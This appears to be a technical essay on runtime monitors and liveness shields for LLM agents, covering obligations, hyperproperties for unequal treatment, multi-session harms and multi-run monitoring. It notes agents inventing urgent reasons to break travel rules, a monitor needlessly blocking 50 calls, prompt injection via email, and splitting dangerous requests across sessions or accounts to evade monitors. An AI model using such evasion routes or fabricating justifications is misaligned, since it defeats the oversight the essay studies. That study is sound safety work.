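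A gate can't help with a missing action when no later action depends on it. For example, a chatbot may leave out a warning, or an agent may fail to report an error or abandon its task midway. Without a deadline, such omissions usually can't be confirmed until the run ends, when an endpoint filter can catch them too. To catch the unreported error, the filter needs access to the tool's error message, because the agent's closing message doesn't mention the error.

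A check on the final output comes early enough for text that the system has held back, but an agent has already acted by the time its run ends. For example, it may have refunded a customer without sending a confirmation, and someone still has to send it.

Tests of monitors for such obligations are scarce. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined two collections of attacks on agents and found that the data mostly lacked approvals, timestamps and state changes. As a result, general rules about obligations only flagged risky types of action, which a list of keywords could do equally well.

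### Steering towards an obligation

A *liveness shield* blocks unsafe actions, as an ordinary shield does, and also steers the system towards what it still has to do. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany describes its project on this in *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*.

The method in Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), *Follow the STARs*, is for systems that choose each action at random from learned probabilities. It needs a map of the system's states and actions, but not the probabilities of what happens after an action. From this map and a formal requirement, the software works out which actions are unsafe, which the system must eventually stop taking, and which groups of actions it must not neglect forever. It then changes the probability μ(a) of action a to

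- 0, if a is unsafe,
- μ(a) − γ · n_a, if the system must eventually stop taking a, where n_a is how often it has taken a so far,
- μ(a) + γ · n_H, if a belongs to a group H that the system must not neglect, where n_H is the number of chances it has missed since it last took an action from H.

The software sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The constant γ controls the strength of the shield's effect.

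Suppose the refund agent has paid a customer and confirms the refund with probability 5% at each step. With γ = 0.2, one missed chance raises the weight of confirming from 0.05 to 0.25 and its probability to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.95), or 21%. After five missed chances, the probability is 53%. The chance that the agent confirms within six steps rises from 26% to 92%.

To make confirmation certain, the method also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a small threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 1%, this happens only after the agent has missed 470 chances to confirm. The agent would almost certainly have confirmed long before then, but the method guarantees only that it will confirm eventually.

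By a theorem that holds under certain conditions, a small enough γ keeps the system's performance arbitrarily close to what it was without the shield. This is possible because the obligation has no deadline. If a shop must send its customers a confirmation within five steps, the shield has to push harder toward that action or force it when time runs out.

In tests on 383 random grids, the shield made a simulated robot that had learned to collect rewards keep returning to a target area. A higher γ produced more visits and less reward, particularly when the target was far from the rewards. At a similar reward, the robot visited the target far more often with the shield than when its movements were made more random. The researchers couldn't compare the shield with the closest rival tools because they had no access to them.

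### Agents that follow a manual

A language model agent has no ready-made map of states. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, build one from the manual that the agent is supposed to follow. In their example, a company's rules for business trips require a distance check before any booking, forbid flights under 500 km, and allow business class only for urgent reasons. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason, or never booked anything. The shield works as follows:

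1. Before deployment, language models translate the manual into formal rules. One model writes the rules, another writes test runs to challenge them, and a third settles disagreements.
2. Software treats the rules as a game between the agent and its environment. For each situation, it marks the calls that are unsafe and those that bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty.
3. While the agent works, another model, the *labeler*, turns the user's request and any free-text results into events that the rules can refer to.
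4. If a call is unsafe, the shield blocks it, quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call. If the call is allowed but a duty remains open, the shield adds a reminder to the result.
5. If the agent tries to finish with a duty open, the shield refuses.

The suggestions matter because an agent may get stuck if it receives only refusals. On a booking task, rules in the style of *AgentSpec* blocked business class in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and five runs ended without a flight. Another monitor, DynaGuard, wrongly required the user's confirmation and blocked 50 calls in a row.

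The table gives the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, alone | GPT-5.4 mini, with shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, alone | Claude Haiku 4.5, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Medical tasks from a video game | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The shield did better in all eight comparisons, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. The same research group built both the shield and this benchmark, which might help the shield. But on a benchmark from other researchers, the small model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on banking tasks with the shield. The shield doesn't always beat simpler rules. With Qwen3.6, *AgentSpec* rules scored 84% on single attempts in company operations, while the shield scored 79%.

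A weak labeler can make an agent do worse with the shield than without it. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, an agent based on Qwen3 succeeded three times in a row on 80% of the video-game tasks. With five open models not specially trained for labeling, that share fell to between 2% and 7%, well below the agent's rate without a shield.

Anand and colleagues also limit how long the shield can keep the agent from finishing. On the benchmark in the table, the agent can finish after 25 calls even if duties remain open. Some limit is sensible, because an agent can't fulfil a duty if, for example, the payment provider is down, but with this limit, omissions can still occur. The shield also covers only tool calls. It could make the refund agent send a confirmation, but it couldn't ensure that the text was correct, or that a medical chatbot's answer included a warning.

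### Requirements on many runs together

Checking the shop's fourth rule, that refund decisions do not differ by customer group, requires comparing runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system meets it if each of the system's traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of traces. A system meets a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H, where T is the set of all traces the system can produce.

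The standard example is *non-interference*, which requires that secret information has no effect on what the public can observe. For a system that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, it can be written as:

for all traces t and t′ in T, if t and t′ have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs.

This becomes a strict form of the shop's rule if we treat the customer's group as the secret and the refund decision as the public output. Two claims that differ only in the customer's group must then get the same decision.

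No rule about single traces can express the shop's ban on unequal treatment. Suppose trace A approves Ana's claim for a broken €80 kettle, and trace B refuses an identical claim from Ben, who belongs to another group. A system that only ever produces A treats nobody unequally, so a rule about single traces would have to accept A. For the same reason, it would have to accept B. It would then also accept a system that produces both, even though that system treats Ana and Ben unequally.

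Ordinary temporal logic can't express such rules either, because its formulas refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) therefore adds phrases such as "for all runs π and π′".

A language model usually picks its tokens at random, so the agent might have refused Ana on another day. Ana's and Ben's traces together would prove a violation only if the agent always responded to the same claim in the same way. The shop therefore has to compare the rates at which the agent approves comparable claims from each group, and it can only estimate those rates.

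Suppose it examines 200 comparable claims from each group. The agent approved 160 from group 1 (80%) and 140 from group 2 (70%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 · 0.2/200 + 0.7 · 0.3/200) ≈ 0.043

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 to 18 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that a gap exists, but the gap could be trivial or very large. With 50 claims per group and the same rates, the interval would run from −7 to 27 points, and the shop couldn't rule out chance. To estimate the gap to within one point either way, the shop would need about 14,200 claims per group.

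Even a precise estimate doesn't show which of the 60 refusals in group 2 were unfair. It also doesn't show that the customer's group caused the gap, because group 2 may have sent in more claims with missing receipts.

A paired test deals with the second problem. The shop submits each claim twice to a copy of the agent, changing only the details that indicate the group. Suppose that in 200 pairs, the agent approves both versions 135 times, only the group 1 version 25 times, only the group 2 version 5 times, and neither 35 times. The approval rates are again 80% and 70%, but the interval for the difference narrows to about 5 to 15 points because differences between claims no longer add noise. The shop also doesn't need to record real customers' groups, which it may have good reasons to avoid. The result still depends on whether the invented claims resemble real ones.

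### Harm spread over several sessions

Suppose the agent may give a customer goodwill credits of up to €50 per conversation and €100 per month. A customer opens five conversations in one month and gets €40 in each. No single conversation exceeds either limit, but the customer ends up with €200.

This differs from unequal treatment because the shop can turn it back into an ordinary safety property. If the shop joins all of one customer's conversations into a single trace, the third credit raises the total from €80 to €120 and completes a bad prefix. As with the daily limit on payments, a gate that keeps a running total can refuse that credit. The gate needs to store only one number per customer, so the shop doesn't have to keep the conversations for this purpose.

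Information is harder to add up. Someone could ask for the parts of a dangerous procedure in separate conversations, and each answer could be harmless and useful to students even though the collection is dangerous. No counter measures how much of the procedure the answers cover, so a monitor would have to store the earlier answers, or a summary of them, and judge them together with the new one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a similar pattern in an agent's actions, where instructions hidden in an email or web page lead the agent through a series of individually ordinary tool calls. If those calls all belong to one run, the monitor at least has them in one place.

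Memory across sessions considerably reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company that links these conversations to look for rare misuse has to store them for everyone. The records could leak, or the company could later use them for something else. The company can protect privacy better by keeping only brief notes on a few very dangerous subjects and deleting them after some weeks. But a patient person can wait until the notes are gone, or use several accounts or several companies' chatbots. Longer memory also brings more false alarms, since a chemistry student may cover many sensitive subjects over two years without any bad intent.

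### What several runs can show

Some rules concern what a system *could* do, such as "if the agent can approve this request, it can't also refuse it". A single run shows only what the system did, so neither an approval nor a refusal proves a violation by itself. Two runs of the same system on the same request, one with each outcome, do prove it.

In their 2025 paper *If At First You Don't Succeed*, Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb worked out how much monitors gain from observing several runs. Their passive monitor saves relevant traces from each run and, after each run, checks whether the traces collected so far prove a violation.

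Observing several runs lets a monitor handle additional rules, those with an "or" in them. The rule about approving and refusing is one, since it means that the agent can't approve *or* can't refuse. Earlier work had shown that a monitor limited to one run can't handle such rules in general. A monitor that observes several runs can, if the steps before the "or" are *deterministic*, meaning that the same step from the same state always leads to equivalent states.

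This condition is necessary because a trace doesn't show everything about a system's state. Suppose the rule applies after the agent has looked up an order. In one run the agent then approves, and in another it refuses. If the lookup can leave the agent in different states, it may have been able only to approve in one and only to refuse in the other, in which case it hasn't broken the rule.

Achilleos and colleagues prove that if the system's internal steps are also deterministic, their monitors can detect every violation of these rules, and that the class is as large as it can be for monitors of this type. No number of runs can refute "the agent can approve this request", because the agent might approve it on the next run. The monitors also can't detect violations of rules that something must eventually happen.

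The minimum number of runs depends on how the rule is written. Let b(R) count the extra traces that rule R requires beyond the first. Then

b(R₁ or R₂) = b(R₁) + b(R₂) + 1, and b(R₁ and R₂) = the smaller of b(R₁) and b(R₂)

and b is 0 for a plain prohibition. The monitor needs at least b(R) + 1 traces, if the alternatives in each "or" start with different actions. To prove a breach of "the agent can't approve, or can't refuse, or can't pass the request on", it therefore needs three.

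That is only a minimum, because a passive monitor can't make the agent show its other behaviour. If the agent refuses a request once in 100 runs, the shop needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a refusal. Rules that apply repeatedly during a run can also require more traces than the formula gives, with no fixed upper limit.

Language model agents rarely meet the determinism condition, since two runs with the same tool calls can contain different text. A developer could save the agent's full input and a copy of the database at some point, then start many runs from that state. This would show whether the agent decides the same claim inconsistently, but comparing groups would still require the statistics above.

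### Eight harms compared

In the table, an endpoint filter suffices only if it can prevent the harm without help from another check.

| Harm | Does one run contain a bad prefix? | Earliest detection | Does an endpoint filter suffice? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund before the identity check | Yes, ending with the refund | When the agent proposes the refund | Only if the shop queues refunds | A gate before the refund tool |
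| Dangerous instructions in an answer | Yes, once the text is usable | At the first usable detail, or earlier by prediction | Yes, if it recognises the harm and the user sees nothing before the check | A streaming classifier if users read along |
| Missing warning about side effects | Only at the end, or when no room is left | At the end, or when no room is left | Yes, if the system can write another answer | Nothing, if the text is held back |
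| Refund never confirmed | Only at a deadline or the end | At the deadline, or when the agent tries to finish | No, it finds the gap but doesn't fill it | A deadline and a liveness shield |
| Wrong departure time in a message | Yes, if the rule forbids any false statement | When the agent drafts the message | Only if messages wait and the filter compares them with the records | A check of each message against tool results |
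| Credits split over several conversations | No, but the joined history does | At the credit that exceeds the limit | No | A running total per customer |
| Dangerous knowledge built from harmless answers | No, but the joined history may | When the next answer would make the collection usable | No | Memory across sessions, at a cost to privacy |
| Unequal treatment of customer groups | No | When the gap clearly exceeds the sampling error | No | Statistics over many runs, or paired tests |
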